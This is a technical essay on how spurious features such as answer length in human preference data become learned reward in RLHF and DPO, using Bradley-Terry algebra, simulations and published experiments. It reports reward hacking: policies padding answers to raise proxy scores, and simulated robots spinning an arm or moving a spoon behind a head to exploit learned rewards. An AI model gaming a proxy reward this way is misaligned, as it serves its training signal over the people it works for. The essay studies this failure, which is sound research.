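# How spurious features in human preference data become learned reward

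## Preference data, reward models and what counts as a confounder

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A separate network, the *reward model*, learns from these choices to give any answer to a prompt a single score, and the language model then learns to write answers that score high. Developers rely on RLHF where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, as with most advice, explanation and conversation.

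A reward model is trained on pairs of answers and labels marking the preferred one, with no direct measure of quality, so it can learn to reward any property that tends to go with the preferred answer. Length is the best-known example; others are bullet points, flattery and a confident tone. A property that predicts the label in the training data without making the answer better is a *spurious feature*. Much of the literature calls these features confounders, but that word has a narrower meaning in statistics, and the difference matters when someone tries to remove one.

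### From two answers to a trained policy

Suppose a user types "How do I stop my bicycle brakes from squealing?" and the system samples two answers. Answer A is fifty words long and gives two steps, wiping the rims with alcohol and then angling the pads so that their front edge touches first. Answer B is two hundred words long. It gives the same two steps and a useful third, sanding the glaze off old pads, but it also restates the question, remarks on how annoying the noise is and ends with encouragement. The user picks B. The prompt, the two answers and the user's choice form one *preference pair*, which records B as chosen and A as rejected but doesn't include the reason for the choice.

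Crowdworkers for Anthropic produced pairs in much this way for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They wrote their own messages, saw two responses at every turn, sometimes from one model and sometimes from two, and chose one to continue the conversation with. The researchers told them to choose the more helpful and honest response, but otherwise left the meaning of "helpful" to their intuition. The interface recorded how strong each preference was, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, regardless of strength. Workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

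To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the *Bradley-Terry model*, which statisticians first used to rank players from the results of their matches. It makes the chance of choosing one answer over another a logistic function of the difference in their scores. For a prompt x and a score r:

P(B chosen over A) = σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If B scores 1.2 and A scores 0.2, the gap is 1 and the predicted chance of choosing B is 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all pairs. With a gap of 1, the user's choice of B gives a loss of 0.31. If she had picked A, the loss would have been 1.31 and the correction to the scores would have been larger.

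*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) states what this formula assumes about people. Every answer has a fixed utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to each answer and picks the higher total, and the difference between the two biases is a random draw from one logistic distribution, whatever the answers are. Such random biases average out, but a liking for long answers that most annotators share does not, because it favors the longer answer in pair after pair, and the model can only fit it as part of the utility. The reward model also cannot estimate each answer's utility separately, since a given answer typically appears in a single comparison, so it has to generalize from features. In the simplest case, where the score is a weighted sum of features, the fit becomes a logistic regression of the choice on the differences between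 the two answers' features, and length can receive a weight like any other feature.

Only differences in score enter the formula. Adding 5 to the scores of both brake answers doesn't change any predicted probability, and neither does adding a different number for each prompt, if both answers to that prompt get it. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore determine the reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ by such a shift, and show that equivalent functions imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. So a score of 4 on brakes and 2 on taxes is not evidence that the brake answer is better. A property that both answers share also cancels, so a topic that draws long answers from every model doesn't by that fact alone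 add to the weight on length. Comparisons across prompts, which Sun and his coauthors recommend for other reasons, would leave only one overall constant undetermined.

The language model in training goes by the name of *policy*. Its developers want a high score, but not at any price, because the reward model is reliable only on answers resembling those it learned from. So they maximize

the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

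where y is an answer that the policy π writes to x, π_ref is the model before this stage of training, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two distributions over answers have drifted apart. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point. The best possible policy has a simple form:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Say the starting model writes A 60% of the time and B 40%. If B's reward is higher by 1, setting β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of B by about 7.4, which raises its share to 83%. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000 and A almost disappears. The arithmetic is the same whether B's extra point came from the sanding tip or the padding, so the learned score is properly called a *proxy reward*, as distinct from the true quality it stands for.

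Adding a constant to every reward score doesn't change the resulting policy, but rescaling the scores can. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still produce different policies.

Two shortcuts replace parts of this procedure. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, solves the last formula for r and substitutes the result into the Bradley-Terry loss. Z(x) cancels, so the policy trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Best-of-N* leaves the policy's weights unchanged, draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

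Answers selected by a reward model can also end up in later preference data. In the Anthropic project, workers made 44,000 helpfulness comparisons between samples from the initial assistant, and another 52,000 with models whose answers an earlier reward model had picked, usually from sixteen candidates. Any bias in that earlier model affected which answers the next round of judges saw.

### Three routes from length to the label

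Suppose that longer answers, like B in the pair about the brakes, win more than half the time across a whole dataset. Three different mechanisms could produce this pattern, and that pair is compatible with each.

Annotators may like length itself. The user skims both answers, assumes the fuller one is more careful and picks B. She would have picked it even without the sanding tip. The causal diagram is a chain, padding → length → choice. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) explains length bias in this way, suggesting that annotators may unconsciously associate longer responses with more comprehensive ones. The Anthropic data give a clearer example with a different feature, as workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. A dead link is useless, so they were presumably influenced by the appearance of a source. Early in that project, roughly twenty prolific workers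 had supplied about 80% of the data, so a few people's tastes could have a large effect.

Length may instead only correlate with something that annotators rightly value. This time the user reads closely, wants the sanding tip and picks B despite the padding. The diagram is length ← thoroughness → choice, with no arrow from length to choice. This kind of correlation is common. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges, in discussing the limits of its own correction, that thorough explanations with supporting evidence usually rate above brief, vague ones and naturally take more words. The correlation can also come from how the pairs were assembled. If a strong and a weak model supply the two answers, and the strong one writes both better and longer, then length indicates which model wrote the answer, and the diagram is length ← model strength → quality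 → choice.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates how a reward model can learn to reward length even when length has no influence on preference. In the simulation, a hidden variable drives both content quality and length, and preference equals twice the quality plus noise. The reward model receives an exact measure of length but only an imprecise measure of quality. It gives weight to length because length carries information about quality that the imprecise measure misses, so padding an answer raises its score without improving the content. A statistical adjustment for length reduces that weight to about zero. The simulation is limited as evidence about real data because it assumes that length has no influence on preference, and a developer with real preference pairs does not know whether this holds.

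Whether longer responses indicate a stronger model depends on which models are being compared. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, where an AI judge compares chatbots with a baseline, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) observed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that proprietary models often wrote shorter responses and rose in the ranking once the researchers controlled for length.

The remaining possibility lies outside the answers, in the user. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a detailed answer that suits one user is too verbose for another. Our user might be a patient hobbyist who has asked for detail throughout the conversation. The system therefore samples one expansive answer, B, along with the short A, and she prefers B because she is patient. A hurried commuter with the same question has asked for brevity throughout, so he gets two answers of about fifty words each and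 has no long one to reject. When the two users' choices are pooled, people seem to prefer longer answers, mostly because those who dislike them were rarely shown one. In the causal diagram, the user affects both the answers shown and the choice (answers shown ← user → choice), and the answers also affect the choice directly.

### Confounders, mediators and by-products

Causal statistics distinguishes mediators from confounders. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, define a *mediator* as the middle of a chain, X → Z → Y, and a *confounder* as a common cause, X ← Z → Y. Both patterns create an association between X and Y, and holding Z fixed removes it. This helps when Z is a confounder, because the association is misleading, but when Z is a mediator it removes a real effect of X.

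Whether a variable is a confounder depends on which effect we want to estimate. For preference data as a whole, we want to know how the answers shown affect the choice. The user's patience is then a confounder in the strict sense, because it affects which answers appear and, separately, which one wins. The strength of the model that wrote answer B is not a confounder, provided the annotator does not know which model wrote which answer, because it can affect the choice only through the text. If we ask about the effect of length alone, thoroughness is also a confounder, since it affects both the length and the choice. Under either question, a sufficiently good reward model could detect thoroughness from the text, but the text may contain no information about the user's patience, in which case no improvement in reading answers will recover it.

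When annotators like length as such, length is a mediator, because whatever made the answer long, such as padding or a model's tendencies, affects their choice through length. Dubois and colleagues describe length as an "undesirable mediator" between the model and the judge's verdict, though they also call it a confounder in the same paper. Work on reward models commonly uses "confounder" in this looser sense, to mean any spurious feature.

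The right correction differs in each case. If the problem is a common cause, the remedy is to compare choices among similar users, or to assign answers without regard to who is asking. If length is a mediator, holding it fixed is right only for measuring the effect that does not pass through length. When the goal is to measure the whole effect, Cinelli and colleagues call this overcontrol, because it blocks part of that effect. If length is merely a by-product of thoroughness, subtracting it also removes some of the thoroughness.

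Adjusting for length is worse in mixed cases. Suppose annotators like length and their patience also influences how long the answers are. A terse model will then reach two hundred words mainly in conversations with patient users, so a comparison at equal length compares its patient users with a talkative model's ordinary users. Cinelli and his coauthors show in general that adjusting for a mediator creates a new bias when an unobserved factor affects both the mediator and the outcome.

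Ordinary pairs do not show which route is at work. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, treat an answer as having two factors, content and length, and argue that randomly sampled pairs cannot isolate the effect of either because the two vary together in natural data. A *counterfactual pair*, two versions of one answer rewritten to differ in as close to a single feature as possible, can come closer. For example, developers could cut the padding from B but keep all three steps. A user who chose B for the sanding tip will now be indifferent or prefer the trimmed version, and her new label teaches the reward model something true. A user who likes bulk will pick the long version again, so new labels from people like her repeat the problem, and someone has to decide to overrule them. If the hobbyist and the commuter disagree, the result depends on whom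 the developers asked.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on which other features are held fixed. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the content of an answer into factors that cause the true reward and factors that do not, and gives length as an example of the latter. Lamparth and colleagues define the term more carefully. They call a feature spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other listed features are held fixed. They expect that length generally won't meet this definition, because it contributes to the true reward through comprehensiveness, even though it also carries hedging and flattery. If the list for the brake answers includes the number of useful steps, the remaining variation in length is padding, and length is spurious. If the list omits the number of useful steps, length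 is the best available sign that B contains a tip that A lacks.

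## How a Bradley-Terry model comes to reward a feature that does not matter

Suppose the list of features does include quality. The reward model can then use both an answer's quality and its length to predict which answer people choose, and training gives each feature a weight. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that length nearly always gets some weight, however many pairs the developer collects, even though quality explains the choices and length is only correlated with quality. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, which also show an important exception.

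### Logistic regression on differences

Let φ be the list of an answer's features and θ the list of weights on them, so that the score is the weighted sum θ·φ. Each preference pair then enters training as a single list of differences, Δ = φ(chosen) − φ(rejected). The loss on that pair is

−log σ(β θ·Δ)

For a reward model, β is 1, and this is the logistic regression on differences already described. The same algebra applies to DPO, which Moya and colleagues analyze first, but there β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and θ is the change from that model's weights.

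Each pair pushes the weights in the direction of its own Δ, with a strength of β times the probability that the model currently gives to the rejected answer. Before training, that probability is one half for every pair, so the average push is (β/2)μ, where μ is the average of Δ over the dataset. If chosen answers are longer on average, μ has a positive length entry, and the first training step makes the model reward length.

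As the scores separate, the pushes weaken. While the margins βθ·Δ stay well below 1, the logistic curve is close to a straight line, σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4, and the average push becomes

(β/2) μ − (β²/4) Σθ

Here Σ is a matrix of average products. Its diagonal holds the average squared difference in each feature, and the entry off the diagonal holds the average of the quality difference times the length difference. The weights stop moving when the two terms balance:

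Σθ = (2/β) μ

The labels enter this equation only through μ. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a pair flips the sign of both differences and leaves their product unchanged, so Σ depends only on which pairs the annotators saw.

### Mean bias and leakage

Choose units in which the average squared difference is 1 for both features, and let ρ be the correlation between them, meaning the average product. Solving the equation for length gives

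length weight = (2/β) · (μ_length − ρ μ_quality) / (1 − ρ²)

Moya and colleagues call the part with μ_length *mean spurious bias*. Chosen answers are longer on average, so the model learns to reward length. They call the part with ρ *correlation leakage*. Differences in quality and length are correlated, so some of the weight that belongs to quality ends up on length. Either one alone can make the model reward length. For example, with β = 1, no correlation and a mean length difference of 0.12, length gets a weight of 0.24.

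A developer who evened out the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers, but left the correlation between length and quality in place, would train a reward model to penalize length. With a correlation of 0.4 and a mean quality difference of 0.30, for example, the length weight is about −0.29. Longer answers tend to be better in these data but win no more often, so the best fit counts length against an answer.

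Mean bias and leakage can cancel. With β still 1, the correlation still 0.4, and mean differences of 0.30 for quality and 0.12 for length, mean bias adds about 0.29 to the length weight and leakage subtracts about 0.29. The resulting weights are 0.60 on quality and 0 on length, even though chosen answers are clearly longer.

Next suppose the annotators also like length. They see the same pairs, so Σ is unchanged, but longer answers win more often and the mean length difference rises to 0.20. If the mean quality difference is still 0.30, the weights become about 0.52 on quality and 0.19 on length. The weight on quality falls because part of that 0.30 now comes from annotators picking the longer answer.

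The model therefore gives length weight only for the part of the length gap that quality does not explain. With a quality gap of 0.30 and a correlation of 0.4 between quality and length, quality explains a length gap of 0.12.

### What "generically" leaves out

Under the theorem, the length weight is *generically* nonzero if the mean length difference or the correlation is nonzero. In the first example both are nonzero, but the weight is zero. The example is consistent with the theorem because a footnote defines "generically" as outside a set of problem instances of measure zero. The weight is zero only if the two terms cancel exactly, which has probability zero when μ and Σ are picked at random.

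But annotators do not produce μ at random. Suppose they follow Bradley-Terry on quality alone, with weight w. When two answers differ in quality by d, the better one wins with probability σ(βwd), so for small margins the average quality difference between chosen and rejected answers is βw/2. By the same calculation, the average length difference is ρβw/2, and quality accounts for exactly that amount, whatever the correlation. A reward model that can represent quality exactly therefore always falls into the exceptional set. The first example is this case, with w = 0.60.

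The conclusion also holds without the small-margin approximation. *Mind the Gap* (2026) proves that if preferences follow Bradley-Terry for some true reward, and the model can represent that reward, the best possible score is the true reward. So even a strong correlation between length and quality does not by itself cause a reward model to reward length.

The model can still reward length temporarily during training. If we train the model from the first example in small steps, its length weight rises to about 0.09 by the time its quality weight reaches 0.37, then falls back to zero. Stopping training early therefore leaves some weight on length.

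The weight on length survives to the end of training only if something goes wrong. In the simplest case, annotators prefer longer responses, so the reward model captures their preferences accurately but measures quality wrongly. Three other failures can have the same effect, and two of them can occur even when annotators have no preference for length.

**Imperfectly measured quality.** *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* simulates this failure, and the equation shows how large its effect can be. Suppose true quality differences have variance 1 and annotators follow Bradley-Terry with a weight of 1 on those differences. The model receives a quality signal with added noise of variance 1, and an exact measure of length, which correlates 0.5 with true quality. The equation then gives a weight of about 0.43 to the quality signal and 0.29 to length. Without the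 noise, the weights would be 1 and 0.

These are the weights a statistician would choose to estimate quality from the two readings. On the training data, the score accounts for 57% of the variation in true quality with both readings and 50% with the noisy signal alone, so removing length would make the model less accurate on ordinary answers. But with length included, a writer can gain 0.29 points by adding one unit of pure padding.

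A Bradley-Terry model can reward an irrelevant feature because its link function is wrong. The link is the curve that turns a gap in reward into a probability of choice, and Bradley-Terry assumes that it is logistic. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, points out that a wrong link can bias the inferred rewards, and that DPO builds in the logistic link. Suppose that in half of the pairs the better answer is better by one point and also one unit longer, while in the other half it is better by three points and the lengths are equal. Annotators ignore length and pick the better answer 80% of the time in both halves. To match that rate, the model needs a score gap of 1.39 in every pair, so it puts a weight of 0.46 on quality and 0.92 on length. If the better answer had been longer in the three-point pairs instead, the length weight would have been negative.

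A wrong link function does not give length any weight when the differences in length and quality are jointly normal and the labels depend on quality alone. It then scales all the weights by the same factor, so the weight on length stays at zero. Real differences in length and quality are unlikely to be jointly normal.

The logistic link is also wrong when labels are perfectly accurate. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, explain the theorem under assumptions that favor the developer, including that no label ever favors the worse answer. But a Bradley-Terry model with finite weights always gives the worse answer some chance of being preferred, so this assumption rules out the one case in which the logistic model would be exactly right.

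**A hidden common cause.** A patient hobbyist and a hurried commuter may each choose exactly as a Bradley-Terry model predicts. But the hobbyist sees most of the long answers, so long answers win more often in their pooled choices than the quality of the text can explain. A model trained on those choices fits the excess by rewarding length.

### Which failures the simulations contain

Moya and colleagues test the theory in simulations that differ in what keeps the spurious weight nonzero. Three of the simulations use a linear model, five causal and five spurious features, and 10,000 pairs.

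- In the simplest there are no annotators. The researchers draw the feature differences from a normal distribution whose means they set by hand, so nothing ties μ to Σ. The spurious weights rise to about the predicted values.
- In another, the annotator follows Bradley-Terry on both causal and spurious features, which is annotator taste. The model recovers the taste. Its weights are larger than the straight-line formula predicts, because the logistic curve flattens at large margins, and a correction for the flattening restores the match.
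- In the remaining one, the labels depend on the causal features alone and the model receives those features exactly. Here the weight ought to vanish. During training it overshoots and then drifts downward, but after 15,000 steps it is still above the prediction. The researchers attribute the gap to margins that have outgrown the approximation. A run that had not finished its return toward zero would look the same.

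In the neural-network experiment, a hidden quality variable determines the labels. The network receives ten noisy causal readings of that variable, ten spurious features and one further shortcut feature, all mixed together by a random network. The listed settings give the shortcut a coefficient of 6 on quality and noise of 0.15, while the causal readings have noise of 1.0. If those settings are right, the shortcut measures quality far better than the causal readings do, and it would be surprising if the network did not use it.

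In the language-model experiment, a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, chooses between two hotels. A hotel's true utility depends on price, distance, star rating and amenities. Lobby size, building age, number of employees and similar details do not affect utility, but they follow it with a strength of 0.99 in the 5,000 training pairs. The labels always favor the hotel with higher utility, so the Bradley-Terry link is wrong. The model must also infer utility from a paragraph of prose, so its measure of quality is imperfect. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two problems. After DPO, the model picks the better hotel 92% of the time on pairs like those in training, 74% when the irrelevant details no longer follow utility, and 64% when they run against it.

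An appendix on reward models covers a case outside the theorem, in which the spurious feature changes in step with one particular causal feature in every comparison. No number of such comparisons can separate the effects of the two features, and gradient descent starting from zero gives them equal weight.

None of these simulations includes users who influence both the answers shown and the choice, so they don't test the strict kind of confounder. Together, they confirm the algebra and show that its conclusion can hold even when the model isn't linear. They are weaker evidence of how heavily a reward model weights length when trained on real preferences, because the researchers chose the strength of every correlation.

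### Why more of the same data does not help

The equation Σθ = (2/β)μ describes a dataset of unlimited size, so if its solution gives length a weight of 0.19, more pairs from the same source will only bring the fitted weight closer to 0.19.

Moya and colleagues turn this into a bound on performance after deployment. They split the shortfall from the best possible weights into two parts. The *estimation* part comes from having finitely many pairs and shrinks roughly as one over the square root of their number, apart from a small remainder due to regularization. The *shift* part is the gap, measured on the deployment data, between the weights that are best for the training data and those best for deployment. They call it irreducible because it does not depend on sample size.

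The shift part does damage only if the relationship between length and quality changes. In the example with annotator taste, the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers is about 0.195, of which quality contributes 0.157 and length 0.038. If the relationship disappears, the average gap falls to 0.157, and length also adds noise to individual comparisons. If it reverses, so that better answers are shorter by the same 0.20, the gap falls to 0.119, a loss of almost two fifths.

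The neural network behaves as the bound predicts. When the spurious correlations are reversed, its accuracy stays near 25%, well below chance, whether it trains on 2,000 pairs or 128,000.

A similar result for the linear model is harder to reconcile with the theory. Accuracy under reversal settles just below chance, but according to the listed settings, the labels depend only on the causal features, so an unrestricted fit should put no weight on the spurious ones. Those runs cap the overall size of the weights at 1. If the cap binds, it favors spreading weight across correlated features, which may explain the result.

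"Irreducible" therefore means only that more pairs from the same source would not fix the problem. A different mix of pairs changes μ and Σ, and so changes the solution. The paper's remedy changes the mix by adding randomly labeled ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features.

### A small weight on a cheap feature

A length weight of 0.29 looks harmless on the training pairs, where two answers to one prompt seldom differ by more than two or three units of length and length is a fair guide to quality. But a policy in training can lengthen its answers beyond that range without improving them. Adding five units of padding takes no skill and earns 1.43 points, while writing an answer that is three units better earns only 3 × 0.43 = 1.29 points through the quality signal and requires skill the policy may not have.

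The penalty for moving away from the starting model only partly restrains this. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the odds of an answer by about 17 for each unit of padding. As the policy moves toward long answers, the added words no longer come with better content, so the correlation that led the reward model to give weight to length disappears. Optimizing against the reward model therefore causes the shift that the deployment bound describes.

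*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is an early, systematic demonstration of this, using simulated robots instead of language models. In *Reacher*, an arm has to bring its tip to a target. In *Feeding*, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in *Itch Scratching*, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward, so researchers could check what a learned reward had missed.

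The researchers trained an expert on the true reward and mixed varying amounts of random action into its behavior to get recordings that ranged from good to useless. They used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of these recordings, then trained a small neural network on the labels with the Bradley-Terry loss to learn a reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one. Each pair of figures in the table lists the policy trained on the learned reward first.

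| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Learned reward earned | True reward earned | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The learned rewards ranked unseen recordings almost perfectly but still led to bad policies. In every task, the policy that failed earned a higher learned reward than the one that succeeded, so poor training of the policies cannot explain the failures.

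Reacher is the closest parallel to length. Its true reward depends on the distance to the target and the effort spent, not on joint speed. But in the recordings, joint speeds were slightly higher in high-reward states, and the learned reward gave speed a small positive weight. Moving fast takes the arm little effort, so the policy folded the arm and spun it as fast as it could. The reward model correctly ranked a recording of a folded arm below one of an arm on target, but ranked the folded arm higher once it was spinning. Removing the irrelevant features from the model's input improved performance drastically, and the more of them were left in, the worse performance got.

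Deleting features did not help in the Feeding task because the problem was in a feature that matters, the distance from spoon to mouth. In nearly all recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance predicted the labels about as well as the absolute distance. The learned reward relied on the signed distance, so the robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head, where the signed distance is even lower.

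Other runs reproduced the failure that occurs when quality is measured imperfectly. In a version of Feeding where the reward model's input left out the food, the policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward, also without information about the food, succeeded 99% of the time. In Itch Scratching, the reward model's input contained all the necessary information, but the model did not learn to compute from it whether the robot had scratched. Larger datasets and networks did not help, but adding an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched improved performance sharply.

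Even when the labels fit the model's assumptions, the learned reward can produce bad policies. Tien and colleagues compared error-free labels with labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, as the model assumes. The Bradley-Terry labels gave test accuracy at least as high but far worse policies. The guarantee that the best score equals the true reward assumes unlimited data and doesn't cover situations missing from the pairs. A flexible network trained on a finite set can match the true reward on every training recording and still be wrong about a situation absent from them, such as an arm at full spin. Tien and colleagues measured how far the learned rewards were from the true reward and found this pattern. Rewards learned from Bradley-Terry labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from error-free labels on the states in the training recordings, but further from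 it on the states the policies went on to visit.

These were small networks with a few dozen inputs at most, and a language model's reward has far more features that could take the role speed had here. A label also records only which recording people preferred, not why. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) has people add the reason, for instance that the robot picked up the large box, and reports significantly less confusion between causes and features that merely occur alongside them. But when Tien and colleagues penalized the policy for straying from the training recordings, performance got worse, because the penalty relied on its own learned component, which the policy also exploited.

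## How longer answers came to earn more reward

Like the robot arm's joint speed, the length of a language model's answers is easy to increase and slightly greater in the better examples. From 2020 on, several teams noticed that answers grew longer during RLHF, but they mostly attributed this to the training algorithm. In 2023 two groups traced it to the reward model. The models they used are now obsolete, but their measurements show how a spurious feature passes from preference pairs into a reward and then into a policy.

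### What reinforcement learning changed

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and policies on three public datasets whose labels came from different sources. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and the chosen answer in each pair is the one with more upvotes. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of chat replies that nobody judged. A language model wrote both replies, and the rejected one came from a prompt that asked for, say, an unhelpful reply. Each policy started as a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on sample answers, which the researchers then trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used for RLHF at the time.

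| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was chosen | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 / 230 | 203 / 257 | 59 / 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The researchers generated eight answers to each prompt, calculated the correlation between length and reward, and averaged the correlations across prompts. A correlation of 0.72 means that length accounts for about half of the variation in reward among answers to the same prompt.

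For the last row, the researchers sorted answers from before and after PPO into bins 20 tokens wide and compared average rewards within each bin. On WebGPT, PPO raised the average reward by 0.82 overall, but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. The 0.02 is based on few comparisons, because the trained policy wrote hardly any answers as short as the starting model's. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with policies that a stronger KL penalty had kept closer to the starting model. For these policies, the share of the reward gain that remained among answers of similar length was 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. They suggest that the share was higher on Stack because answers there were already near the length limit, so the policy had little room to add words.

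This method attributes to length any reward that comes with added words. If a policy learned to add the sanding tip to its answer about squealing brakes, the answer would move to a longer bin, and the reward for the tip would count as reward for length. The 2% is therefore a lower bound on the share of the gain that came from better content.

### A reward that only counts tokens

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward with a simple formula, 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when an answer's length equals the target L. They set L to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI's models, then compared each policy's answers with the starting model's. The table gives the win rate over the starting model, with the average number of tokens in parentheses.

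| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length formula reproduced nearly all of the improvement. This may be because the simulated annotators also favor long answers, a possibility the researchers warn about. But on WebGPT and RLCD, policies trained on the length formula won more often than the longest of eight answers, even though they wrote less, so training for length must have changed something else about the answers. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty is responsible. Rambling and repetition would take the policy far from its starting point, so the way to add tokens with the least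 penalty may be to describe things more fully.

The result is therefore stronger evidence against the reward models than against the answers. Whatever improvement PPO produced was about as large when the reward was a token count as when it came from a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preferences.

### From a 56% imbalance to a correlation of 0.72

Reward can become closely tied to length even when the longer answer is preferred in only 56% of pairs. Suppose a Bradley-Terry model can detect only which of two answers is longer. It would need a score gap of just 0.23 to match a 55.7% win rate, yet length would determine the whole score. The correlation between reward and length therefore depends on how much else the model has learned, and on WebGPT it learned little else. Always picking the longer answer beats chance by 5.7 percentage points there, and the trained reward model beat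 chance by 11.5.

Singhal and colleagues looked for the cause by tracking reward models during training. They trained the models for five epochs, or passes through the data, and recorded how far the chosen answer outscored the rejected one in each pair, averaged over the last four epochs. This margin stayed near zero for most pairs, so the models had learned little from them. When the researchers grouped pairs by margin, they found that people had chosen the longer answer more often in groups with higher margins. In the overwhelming majority of pairs where the model confidently gave the rejected answer the higher score, people had chosen the shorter answer.

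When people preferred the shorter answer, the reward model made wrong predictions with high confidence, which should not have happened if length had merely accompanied some quality that the model could detect. The researchers conclude that reward models learn little from most pairs and may rely too heavily on a small set of easy ones in which length predicts the choice. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, where almost none of the reward gain remained when answers of equal length were compared. A larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, was only slightly more accurate.

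PPO then amplified the bias, since adding words was a cheap way to raise the score.

### What the 2023 countermeasures achieved

In some of their countermeasures, Singhal and colleagues changed PPO and left the reward model alone. On WebGPT, tripling the KL penalty, rescaling the rewards, and dropping overlong answers from training each cut the average answer from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128. The simulated annotators rated the policies trained with rescaling or dropping about as good as the one from ordinary PPO. On Stack and RLCD, every change to PPO under which training succeeded produced a policy that won only 41% to 46% of comparisons against ordinary PPO. Subtracting a penalty for length stopped the reward from rising on two of the three datasets. Every successful run still ended with longer answers than the starting model's.

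Other countermeasures changed the preference data. The researchers balanced each dataset by discarding pairs until, at any given difference in length, the longer and the shorter answer won equally often. The correlation between reward and length fell to −0.13 on WebGPT and −0.09 on Stack. Accuracy on WebGPT also fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. On Stack it fell from 70% to 61.9%, but the resulting policy averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the starting model, and beat ordinary PPO 57% of the time. So a reward model could learn something other than length when the data contained it.

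On RLCD, balancing only reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.67 to 0.62. In the linear case, the equation Σθ = (2/β)μ implies that the two should be uncorrelated across balanced training pairs. The correlation may not be zero for other answers, and the researchers measured it on newly generated ones. That may explain why balancing helped so little, though they did not test this.

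The least harmful change to the reward model was adding pairs in which an answer to the question beat an answer to an unrelated question. Although this did not target length, the correlations between length and reward dropped to between 0.35 and 0.43, with no loss of accuracy. The policies' results were less consistent. On Stack, the new policy beat ordinary PPO 58% of the time, but on RLCD it won only 44% of the time and wrote longer answers.

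Answers also grew longer with DPO, which trains without a separate reward model, from an average of 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT and from 203 to 248 on Stack. The direction of the bias depends on which quality the labels measure. When the researchers trained a reward model to judge harmlessness, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, presumably because a short refusal is usually harmless.

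### The same pattern in dialogue

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found a weaker version of this correlation with Anthropic's dialogue data. The correlation between reward and length was about 0.39 for the reward model trained from BLOOMZ, 0.28 for the one from LLaMA and 0.18 for the one from Alpaca. They loosely call length a confounding factor. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* reports that the chosen answer is the longer one in 58% of test pairs in a widely used version of the data, an imbalance similar to Stack's.

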